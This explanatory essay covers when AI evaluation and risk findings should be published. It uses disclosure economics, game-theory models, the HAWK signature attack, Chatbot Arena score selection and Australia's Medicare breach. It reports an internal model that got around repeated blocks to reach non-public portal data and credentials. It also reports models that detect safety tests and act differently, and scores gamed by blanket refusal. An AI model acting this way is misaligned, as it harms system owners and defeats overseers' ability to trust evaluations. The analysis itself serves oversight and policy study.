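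Biological findings do worse on most of these points. After decades of work, scientists still have no vaccine against some viruses, including HIV. Even when they can develop a treatment, they have to test, manufacture and distribute it. In the example, when only one of 40 groups would have made a finding on its own, publishing it is safe only if defenders can protect more than 97.5% of targets. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear research, where the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A biological finding could still be worth publishing if it leads quickly to an effective treatment.

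Weaknesses outside biology can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. AI misuse often exploits something even harder to replace. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases. They were discussing research papers and code, which help attackers more than most evaluation results do.

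They also reject the common defence that someone else would soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned like this, everyone would publish, even when the field would do better to stay silent. They recommend asking which rule the whole field should follow. This is good advice for a body that can set such a rule, but a single evaluator whose competitors will publish next week may achieve very little by waiting.

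AI is now changing the number of attackers who can use what they read. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that help both experts and less experienced researchers use specialised biological software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent using such software may have capabilities that don't show up when evaluators test the two separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested whether an agent can rebuild such software from a published paper. If agents can do this, it may be harder to keep the software away from people who intend harm.

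The case for secrecy is stronger when people who intend harm are better at using published findings, and weaker when they are better at discovering those findings themselves. The table continues the example of the 40 criminal groups.

| Groups that would find the weakness unaided | Groups that could use it once published | Publication helps if the share of targets exposed is below |
|---|---|---|
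| 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| 40 | 80 | 50% |

If AI doubles the number of groups that can use a finding but not the number that can discover it, defenders have to protect more targets for publication to help. If AI also raises the number of discoverers from 10 to 40, withholding the finding prevents much less harm, and publication becomes easier to justify. AI probably increases both numbers, but the balance may differ between fields because finding a software flaw takes a computer, while testing a biological idea may take a laboratory.

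### When advice to defenders also helps attackers

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that publishing only advice on defence can't fully avoid the problem in a large class of conflicts. The paper's model has a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser. The conflict is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Both sides know the payoffs but may be unable to compute their best strategies.

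Defensive advice can be useful to both sides. For example, a guard can protect one of two sites, and a successful attack causes her a loss of 3 at the large site or 1 at the small one. Her best strategy is to guard the large site with probability 3/4, which limits her expected loss to 3/4 wherever the attacker strikes. If an adviser publishes this strategy, the attacker can see that she uses both options and can look for the odds that make her expected loss the same whichever site she guards. If he attacks the large site with probability q, her expected loss is 1 − q when she guards the large site and 3q when she guards the small one. The two are equal when q is 1/4, which is his best strategy.

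Anyone can solve this game without advice. In a game with thousands of sites, finding the guard's best strategy from scratch can be far harder than working back from it to the attacker's, which only requires solving a set of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues prove that an adviser can't meet three conditions at once:

- The advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't compute his.
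- Both sides receive the same advice and can interpret it.

The proof assumes the attacker can solve the linear equations and compute anything the defender can. It covers almost all zero-sum games. The result is interesting only if the attacker couldn't have found his best strategy alone, and that depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about the limits of parallel computing.

The advice can still help the defender, despite the theorem. A defender who follows it never expects to lose more than 3/4, even against an attacker who has also read it. If she had always guarded the large site instead, an attacker who noticed could have made her lose 1 every time. But following public advice also stops her from taking advantage of the attacker's mistakes.

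Mattsson and colleagues use a treasure hunt to show what the defender gives up when information is public. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1. Otherwise, each player gets 1/2.

| Who knows where the treasure is | Defender expects | Attacker expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the defender | 3/4 | 1/4 |
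| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If only the defender knows, she always searches the right place, and the attacker joins her there half the time. If both know, they always split the treasure and are no better off than if neither knew. Publication does no harm compared with silence in this game, but the defender misses out on the 1/4 she would have gained from a confidential report.

Partial publication can sometimes recover this gain. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win whatever the attacker does, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. Each side's expected payoff is 1/2, whether both sides have full information or none. But if the adviser announces the situation only when this helps the defender, and otherwise sends the same message for both remaining situations, the defender's expected payoff rises to 3/4. This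 resembles publishing a fix but not the method of attack. It works only because some facts help one side alone, and they note that the best partial disclosure can be extremely hard to compute.

Selective publication becomes risky when people can infer the withheld results. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game that isn't zero-sum, in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker can't tell which, he makes a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2 and the attacker an expected payoff of 1.5. Suppose an adviser who wants to help the defender can prove publicly that she is strong. The adviser does this whenever she is strong, because the attacker then leaves her alone. But if the adviser publishes nothing, the attacker concludes that she is weak and makes a major attack.

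| | Defender expects | Attacker expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Adviser who speaks when it helps | −3.5 | 2.5 | −1 |

The defender loses far more than the attacker gains. She would have been safer if the adviser had made a binding promise in advance to say nothing, but without one it will always speak up when the defender is strong.

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers could create the same problem. Some experts told the Forum that evaluators should give more detail when they say a model lacks a dangerous capability, and evaluators may give much less when a model has one. A report with little detail would then suggest that the model is dangerous. Evaluators could reduce this risk by deciding, before they see the results, how much detail to publish, much as the bank regulator in the stress-test model announces its grading rule in advance.

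The theorem also no longer applies if the adviser can choose its audience. Mattsson and colleagues mention vetting people before giving them access to advanced models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but an attacker may find it worthwhile to pose as a defender for a long time. Developers could instead give everyone less precise advice, though customers would dislike a deliberately less useful model.

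### The HAWK attack

Publication can also remove a danger before anyone is exposed to it. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message or runs a website. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the model Mythos had found an attack that halved the scheme's effective key size. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Mythos needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

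HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), they had confirmed the attack and said simple fixes, such as doubling the size of the scheme's parameters, would make it uncompetitive. NIST, the American standards agency, now marks HAWK as withdrawn in its list of candidates, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

Almost every factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework favoured publication. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so attackers had no targets. Anthropic's published code worked only on a small version that the designers had provided as a challenge. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking this version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and the code could break it in under four hours on one large server. The two versions intended for real use remained impractical to break. Defenders could protect themselves completely by not adopting the scheme.

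Other people would probably have found the attack before long. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". Two researchers had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible, and Mythos found such a symmetry. A person reached similar results later that week. If that person had already heard that an attack existed, this would be a small example of an idea hazard, since Ducas says the last step is easier when you know where you are going.

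The case is weaker evidence that publication is better than confidential reporting. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and had given advance copies to American officials and companies. The designers might have withdrawn the scheme even if the attack had never been published. But publication let everyone else who was considering HAWK, or working on a similar design, check the reasons for themselves.

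A practical attack on a scheme that banks and browsers already use would be much harder to handle. They would remain exposed until they replaced it, and the people able to replace it would far outnumber HAWK's ten listed submitters. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if an AI model found such an attack, and said that academia, government and industry would all need to help answer that question.

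## How compulsory publication changes what developers test and train

Anthropic could publish the attack on HAWK because it had looked for one. Developers choose which tests to run, and they train their AI models partly to do well on the tests they expect to face. A duty to publish can therefore change which results exist and what the scores mean. The models of disclosure discussed so far mostly leave out these effects, because they take findings as given and cover only who should see them.

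### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

Good test results help a developer sell its product, and bad ones hurt sales. If the developer can withhold bad results, it avoids part of that loss and still gains from the good ones, so testing is worth less to it when it must publish everything it finds. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this problem for firms that don't know how harmful their products are.

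Let h be the harm a customer suffers from the product, and let π(h) be the firm's profit when customers know h. If the firm must publish, a test is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E(h))

to it. If it may stay silent, the test is worth

E[ max(π(h) − π(ĥ), 0) ],

where ĥ is the harm that customers expect from a silent firm. The second value is always larger, so some firms will test only if they are free to hide the result.

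Suppose a developer's model causes each customer a harm h, which is equally likely to be 0 or 8. At price p, the developer has 10 − p − h customers if they know h, and 10 − p − 4 if they know only the average harm. It has no production costs, so its highest possible profit is (10 − h)²/4. That is 25 if customers know the model is harmless, 1 if they know it is harmful and 9 if they know only the average. A test that reveals h costs 5.

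If the law requires the developer to publish any result, testing leads to a profit of 25 or 1, for an average of 13. Without a test, the profit is 9. The test therefore adds 4 but costs 5, so the developer skips it. If the developer could hide a bad result and still make 9, the average profit with testing would be 17. The test would then add 8, which is more than it costs.

Without such a law, customers realise that a developer would have paid for the test and published a good result, so they treat a silent developer's model as harmful. Silence then brings a profit of only 1, so the developer tests. The duty to publish removes this pressure because customers can then infer from silence that the developer didn't test, rather than that it hid a bad result.

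| Rule | Does the developer test? | Developer's profit after the test | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Yes | 8 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| Duty to publish any result | No | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Duty to test and publish | Yes | 8 | 6.5 | 14.5 |

Requiring the developer to test as well as publish restores the lost information. The developer does best when it is required only to publish results, not to test, so its support for such a law would not prove that the law works.

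The ranking of the three rules depends on what the test costs. In this example the test is worth 6 to the developer and its customers together. If it cost 7, a developer with no duties would still run it to avoid suspicion, wasting the money, and the duty to publish alone would be the best rule. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) reaches a similar main conclusion, that sellers who may stay silent have too much reason to investigate and that compulsory disclosure by sellers is desirable.

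The case against relying only on a duty to publish is stronger for AI risk evaluations than in this example, because many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not its customers. If the test also saved outsiders 10, it would be worth running at a cost of up to 16, but a developer that had to publish the result would still pay no more than 4 for it.

A duty to publish can even stop a developer from running a free test, a case that Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) examined in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Suppose a bad result in the example would also bring legal costs of 10. The developer would then make an average profit of 8 if it tested, less than the 9 it makes without testing.

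Customers in the example know what the test costs. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, costs vary between firms and customers can't see them, so customers can't tell a firm that withholds a bad result from one that never tested. Voluntary publication then leads to more testing than compulsory publication, but it lets firms withhold some bad results. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple condition for determining which one is.

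### What a duty to test has to specify

Compulsory disclosure would have no such drawback if a government could control testing perfectly, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules, for instance, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. A rule that merely required AI developers to test for a dangerous ability would leave a similar gap, because developers could satisfy it with a half-hearted attempt to bring out the ability. The rule would also have to specify how hard they must try.

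DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose what to test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. They also find that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. If developers can set their own danger thresholds, the public may learn little more than that every model passed.

Another option is to make developers' testing visible. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) examines which rules give the market the most information about the social and environmental harm a firm's suppliers cause. The best rules let the firm investigate in secret and choose what to publish if it doesn't know about the harm beforehand, but make investigation open and disclosure compulsory if it does. AI developers usually know a good deal about a model before they test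 it formally, which is a reason to favour open testing and compulsory disclosure.

In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2020) find that when owners know more about their assets from the start, compulsory disclosure no longer leads to the best possible outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient. Their concern is efficiency, whereas Wong and colleagues maximise what the market learns.

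There is little direct evidence on how strongly disclosure duties discourage testing. Kao and Cunningham's study of medical devices found that innovation fell, but not mainly because firms could no longer withhold their own reports. That is mildly reassuring, but the study measured new devices, not tests. Doctors and patients also discover many device failures whether or not the maker looks for them, while a dangerous ability in an AI model can stay hidden until somebody tests for it.

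### How known tasks pull training away from everything else

Even a developer that runs every test and publishes every result can change what it trains for. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator that wants AI to be good at everything that matters to society but can test only some of it. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then trains an AI model to get the best score it can. Welfare is the AI model's average performance on all tasks, weighted by how much each one matters.

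Suppose two skills, A and B, are equally important. The developer can reach any levels a and b as long as a² + b² is no more than 1, so more of one means less of the other. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that covers only A, the developer trains only A and average performance is 0.5. The best possible average is 0.71, which the developer would reach by bringing both skills to 0.71.

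Whether publication lowers welfare depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If it would have served customers who needed both skills, the test cuts average performance from 0.71 to 0.5. If it would have neglected both and reached only 0.3 in each, the test raises the average to 0.5. The loss from specialising also shrinks as the test covers more of what matters. If skill A made up 90% of what society cared about, specialising in it would give a weighted average of 0.9, just below the maximum of 0.906.

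Truong and colleagues prove that whenever a fixed, published set of tasks leaves something out, the developer's best response can fall short of the social optimum. Their proof uses an untested task that is very important and that work on the tested tasks does nothing to improve. The theorem shows that such a set can't guarantee the social optimum, but it doesn't show that published benchmarks usually do harm. General improvements in reasoning, for instance, may raise tested and untested abilities together.

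Their remedy is to draw the tasks at random from a secret set. The developer then trains for whatever it thinks might come up.

| What the developer expects | Skill A | Skill B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| A with a probability of 70% | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| A or B, equally likely | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

This can work even if the evaluator has no tasks for skill B, as long as the developer believes it might. An evaluator that knows less than the developer can therefore get better training by revealing less. The loss of welfare is at most

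4B × TV(μ, π̃),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, and TV measures the distance between how much each task really matters, μ, and how likely the developer thinks it is to appear, π̃. A developer that guesses wrong about the test, or guesses right about a biased one, will still train for the wrong things.

### Why secrecy wears off

A score based on one random task is a noisy measure of an AI model's ability. Averaging k tasks cuts the variance of the score to roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between tasks. Using four tasks instead of one halves the typical error, but it also shows the developer four times as many of the evaluator's tasks. In the mathematical model, the upper limit on the resulting loss grows in proportion to n/(n + N), where n is the number of tasks the developer has seen and N is the number that exist. With 400 tasks in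 all and eight revealed each week, this limit reaches half its maximum after 50 weeks.

The evaluator can recover by finding out what its tests miss and adding tasks to cover it. Truong and colleagues suggest finding these gaps through reports of failures in real use and regular audits of coverage. They simulated 200 rounds of testing with 400 tasks and eight skills, which they derived from 48 AI models' answers to a standard benchmark. The simulated evaluator started with tasks for only four of the skills. The loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the gaps, but rose and then fell if it did.

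The worst combination in the simulation was revealing many tasks and updating them slowly, which is how many benchmarks work by default, according to the paper. The simulation supports the logic of the theory but contains no data on how developers respond to secret tests. Everything in the model also depends on what developers believe about a test, which is hard to observe.

### How developers chose which scores to show

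A well-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 during the period studied. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

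Every score contains some luck, so the best of several scores is too high on average even if the models are identical. To measure this, the researchers submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If 27 copies of one model each had a margin of error of 21 points, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

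Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be real, since voters may have preferred one version. But there was no guarantee that the ranked version was the one customers could buy, so a buyer could read an accurate score and still learn little about the product.

Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training on leaderboard data by keeping the amount of training fixed and raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. This is what the two-skill example predicts when a developer trains for A. Companies with many models on the leaderboard also received far more of its data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third.

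Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that it showed Cohere's models too rarely. That conflict of interest is a weak reason to dismiss the experiment with identical copies. The data end in April 2025, so the findings describe the leaderboard's rules at that time.

The study recommends that the organisers permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. Compulsory publication would probably lead companies to submit fewer versions. That would be an improvement here, because much of what repeated testing adds is the chance of a lucky score. Less testing could do harm when developers are searching for a dangerous ability, because each new test may reveal something nobody knew.

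### Leaked questions and models that recognise tests

Leaked test questions inflate a score because the model can reproduce answers it saw in training. Training for a known type of task can instead produce a real but narrow improvement. Keeping questions secret prevents leaks, but Truong and colleagues point out that it doesn't prevent narrow training if the developer still knows which types of task to expect.

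Some models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as the 2026 International AI Safety Report warned. This matters most for risk evaluations, because a model that detects a safety test may look safer than it is, whereas leaked questions usually make a capable model look more capable. New questions don't help if they still look like a test. A duty to publish would then spread a misleading result more widely, and readers couldn't correct for it without knowing how often the model had detected the test.

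### What happened when states published surgeons' death rates

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on how people respond when others publish their results. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were. The adjustments couldn't include everything a surgeon could see. If the formula gave a patient an 8% risk of death and the surgeon thought it was 12%, operating would probably make the surgeon's record look worse.

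In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national records of elderly patients to compare changes in these two states with changes elsewhere. They studied heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on would not affect who was in the sample. They found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Patients also ended up at hospitals better suited to them, but on balance spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards lowered both patients' welfare and total welfare, at least in the short run.

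Later studies found benefits. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, found that New York hospitals with poor ratings lost some of their healthier patients and then improved. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, found that surgeons in Pennsylvania improved about four times as much from learning how they compared with their peers as from the prospect of gaining or losing business.

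These findings don't fully contradict the earlier one. Surgeons can get better at operating while also turning away patients who need surgery, and death rates after surgery exclude patients who never had an operation. Kolstad's result suggests that confidential feedback might have produced much of the improvement, since surgeons responded mainly to what they learned about their own performance.

If a published safety score counts only harmful answers, a developer can improve it by making the model refuse anything that sounds dangerous, including questions from doctors and security staff. This is similar to turning away patients. The study of heart attack patients suggests checking for this by measuring what happens to everyone who needs help, as well as how the model does on the requests it accepts.

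### Remedies and their costs

Secret test sets reduce narrow training, but outsiders can't inspect the questions for mistakes or bias. Truong and colleagues accept that private benchmarks can weaken public accountability. An evaluator could publish questions after retiring them. This would let others check its past work, but it would also show developers what kind of question to expect.

Rotating the tasks limits the damage from leaks, but someone has to write and check the new ones. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. New tasks also make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, unless the evaluator keeps some old tasks or tests the older models again.

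Outside testers can take away a developer's option not to test, provided that they choose the tests and have enough access to run them. Independence alone isn't enough. Chatbot Arena's organisers were outsiders, but their rules still let companies choose which scores to show. Before seeing any results, an outside tester also needs to set a rule for which ones it will publish.

Readers also need test results from both before and after a developer adds safeguards. The earlier results show what a model could do if someone got past the safeguards, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrate this need in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted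 how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Someone who saw only the first column of results would think GPT-4o and o1 equally dangerous, while someone who saw only the second would think o1 as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a formal safety assessment. The models are now old, but the reason for reporting both numbers doesn't depend on which models they tested.

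Developers' reports in early 2025 often omitted results either with safeguards or without them. OpenAI gave both for o1, Anthropic reported on versions of Claude that seldom refused requests, and Google reported only on Gemini with its safeguards in place. Meta said of Llama 3.1 only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". A reader can't tell from this statement how hard Meta looked.

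If developers publish a model's full scores both with and without safeguards, attackers can use a high score without safeguards to identify the model most worth breaking into, and rivals can use it to judge how advanced the model is. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends requiring developers to disclose both scores to approved government bodies, with minimum standards for what the public sees. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the same researchers, suggests that the public should at least learn whether a model exceeded danger thresholds set in advance. The researchers also want government institutes to test models without safeguards themselves, so that officials don't have to rely on the developer's decision about how thoroughly to test.

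## What is lost when results are withheld

Officials who test AI models themselves don't have to take a developer's word for the results, but most buyers, insurers and members of the public do. Even so, a developer may not be able to hide a result by withholding it, because readers can draw their own conclusions from silence, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981. If readers could always do this reliably, disclosure laws would be almost unnecessary. In practice the inference often fails, and the case for disclosure laws depends on the reasons it does.

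### Why silence should give bad news away

Suppose many developers have each tested a model. Each result shows what the model is worth to a buyer, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Developers can publish or withhold their results, but they can't fake them, because buyers can check. Buyers pay whatever they expect a model to be worth.

If every developer stayed silent, buyers would pay 50 for any model. A developer whose model is worth more than 50 would therefore publish. The remaining models would then be worth 25 on average, so buyers would pay only 25 for them, and every developer with a model worth more than that would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would push the price of a silent developer's model down to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only a developer with a worthless model had no reason to publish.

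This argument works only if buyers can check what developers publish. If they couldn't, every developer would claim 100, and buyers would ignore the claims and pay 50. Buyers often can't check public AI results, since most come from a single source.

### How bad results stay hidden

Unravelling also stops early if publishing is costly. A developer may have to pay for outside checks, accept legal risks or show a rival how advanced it is. If all developers with models worth less than t stay silent, buyers pay t/2 for those models. With a publication cost of c, a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence when

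t − c = t/2,

which gives t = 2c. If publishing costs 10, developers with models worth less than 20 stay silent.

Trusting buyers have a similar effect. If a quarter of buyers assume that a silent developer's model is average and pay 50, while the rest work out what silence means, developers with models worth less than 20 again stay silent, even if publishing is free.

The problem is worse when buyers don't know whether a developer has a result at all. Suppose a share p of developers have tested their models and the others can't prove that they haven't. Buyers then pay the same price for untested models, which are worth 50 on average, and for tested models with hidden results. A tested developer hides its result if its model is worth less than that price, t, so

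t = [50(1 − p) + p(t/100)(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p(t/100)].

The solution is t = 100s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p.

| Developers that have a result | Those with a result hide it if their model is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 36% | 44 |
| 75% | 33 |
| 96% | 17 |
| 100% | 0 |

When 75% of developers have a result, a third of them hide it. Of the developers who publish nothing, half are untested and half have bad results. Even if only 4% of developers have no result, a sixth of the others can hide theirs by passing as untested. Buyers pay the right price on average, but they can't avoid the worst models, and a dangerous model may harm people who never bought it.

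### Why a claim of danger is hard to check

A developer can also say that its result would help attackers. This is sometimes true, but outsiders can't judge the claim without seeing the result. Suppose every developer has a result, and a quarter of the results are too dangerous to publish, whatever the models are worth. The calculation is then the same as for the 75% row of the table. Developers whose results are safe to publish but whose models are worth less than 33 also claim that their results are dangerous, and half of all such claims are false.

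Readers could reasonably be more suspicious, because a result that would help attackers is often bad news about the model. If the models with truly dangerous results were worth 25 on average instead of 50, only developers with models worth less than 19 would make false claims, but more than a third of the claims would still be false.

An inspector who saw the results in confidence could fix this by confirming which claims were true. In the first version of the example, honest developers could then sell their models for 50 instead of 33, and the others would have to publish. Honest developers therefore have a reason to welcome inspection. METR did something similar when it published conclusions based on evidence that Anthropic kept confidential, though readers had to trust METR's judgment.

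### What companies can do besides staying silent

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on patterns in the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four ways companies can keep evidence of risk from informing decisions. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Practice | What the company influences | How it might look in AI |
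|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Which research takes place, and how | Skipping a test that could go badly |
| Information visibility | What people inside and outside the company see | Leaving a bad result out of a system card |
| Perceived credibility | How far people trust the evidence | Attacking an outside tester's methods without good reason |
| Information acknowledgment | Whether the company recognises a risk | Never recording that a model crossed a danger threshold |

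Unravelling mainly discourages developers from withholding results, because a sceptical reader can notice that a result is missing. That reader can't easily tell whether a developer tested half-heartedly or its staff avoided putting a concern in writing.

The comparison with older industries gives us reason to expect AI developers to conceal results, but we can't use it to estimate how common this is. Independent researchers are also worse placed with AI in one respect, because they can't study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, whereas they could study smokers, patients and people exposed to chemicals without the manufacturers' help.

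Ezell and Bucknall discuss seven kinds of remedy, including compulsory experiments, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and limits on commercial confidentiality. Another, expanding legal privileges, could keep a company's own safety research out of court. The company would then have less reason to avoid doing the research, but victims might lose the evidence they needed to sue.

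### How Australia learned of a breach 12 weeks late

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model, which was running without the full safeguards of its public products, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the model got around repeated blocks to reach non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It also wrote files to the server.

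OpenAI found the breach while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order emails and messages released to parliament, which can be used to break the delay into stages.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who did not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 | OpenAI's security team |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
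| September 10 to 19 | 9 | The prime minister's office |
| September 19 to 24 | 5 | The public |

OpenAI sent its first notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They had already begun repairs when they confirmed the flaw on September 15. They had no reason to look for the flaw until OpenAI told them, so another intruder could presumably have used it for nearly three months.

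The damage seems to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the model had reached only aggregated medical statistics and no individual's data. He still considered the delay "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

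The first notice also differed from OpenAI's later account. On September 10, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the later statement, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. But an agency that relied on the first version would have had less reason to change its credentials, and it could check that version only by investigating for itself.

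The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, and that the government's procedures were not designed for such an incident. One of its recommendations was to consider compulsory AI safety reporting with a deadline. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but this created no new duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

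A deadline for reporting known incidents could have removed most of the 29 days, but shortening the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would have required better monitoring. A prompt private message to the right people would have been enough for Services Australia to repair the portal, without a public announcement. Publicity was useful because it let parliament and the public question how both OpenAI and the government had behaved.

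### How much developers commit themselves to

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

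A standard borrowed from nuclear power may be too demanding for a field as young as AI risk management, but a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken a commitment.

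The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also depend on the researchers' judgment. Still, if buyers and investors treated vague promises as bad news, companies would have a strong reason to make specific ones. The low scores suggest that this pressure is weak, or that companies think the drawbacks of specific promises outweigh the benefits.

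Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a record of what changed and why. A separate outside review in 2026 found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

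### What outsiders could do with the results

The deploy-or-hold example from the start shows how much a hidden result can matter. One model in five is dangerous, and a test is right 90% of the time. Deploying a safe model yields 10, while deploying a dangerous one causes a loss of 50. Suppose the developer keeps the 10 but other people suffer the loss, and they can recover it only by proving in court that the developer deployed a model that had failed the test.

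A model that fails the test has a 69% chance of being dangerous. If the developer deploys it anyway, the developer gains 3.1 on average and expects to pay 34.6 multiplied by the chance that victims win their case. It therefore deploys the model if that chance is below about 9%. If the developer keeps its results secret, victims will struggle to prove what it knew, so it will deploy the model despite the failure and the test will protect nobody.

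Officials who can't see evaluation results have to choose between a rule that is too lax and one that is too strict. Seeing the results lets them allow most safe models and stop most dangerous ones, which raises the expected total payoff from 0 to 6.2 in the original example. Courts could achieve the same outcome if victims had a better than 9% chance of proving their case, because the developer would then voluntarily hold back models that fail the evaluation.

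Outsiders who can see results and methods can correct mistakes. Singh and colleagues could expose the inflated scores on Chatbot Arena because they had its data and could submit their own models. A developer's staff may find an error in an internal test, but they may also share the assumption that caused it or have a reason not to look.

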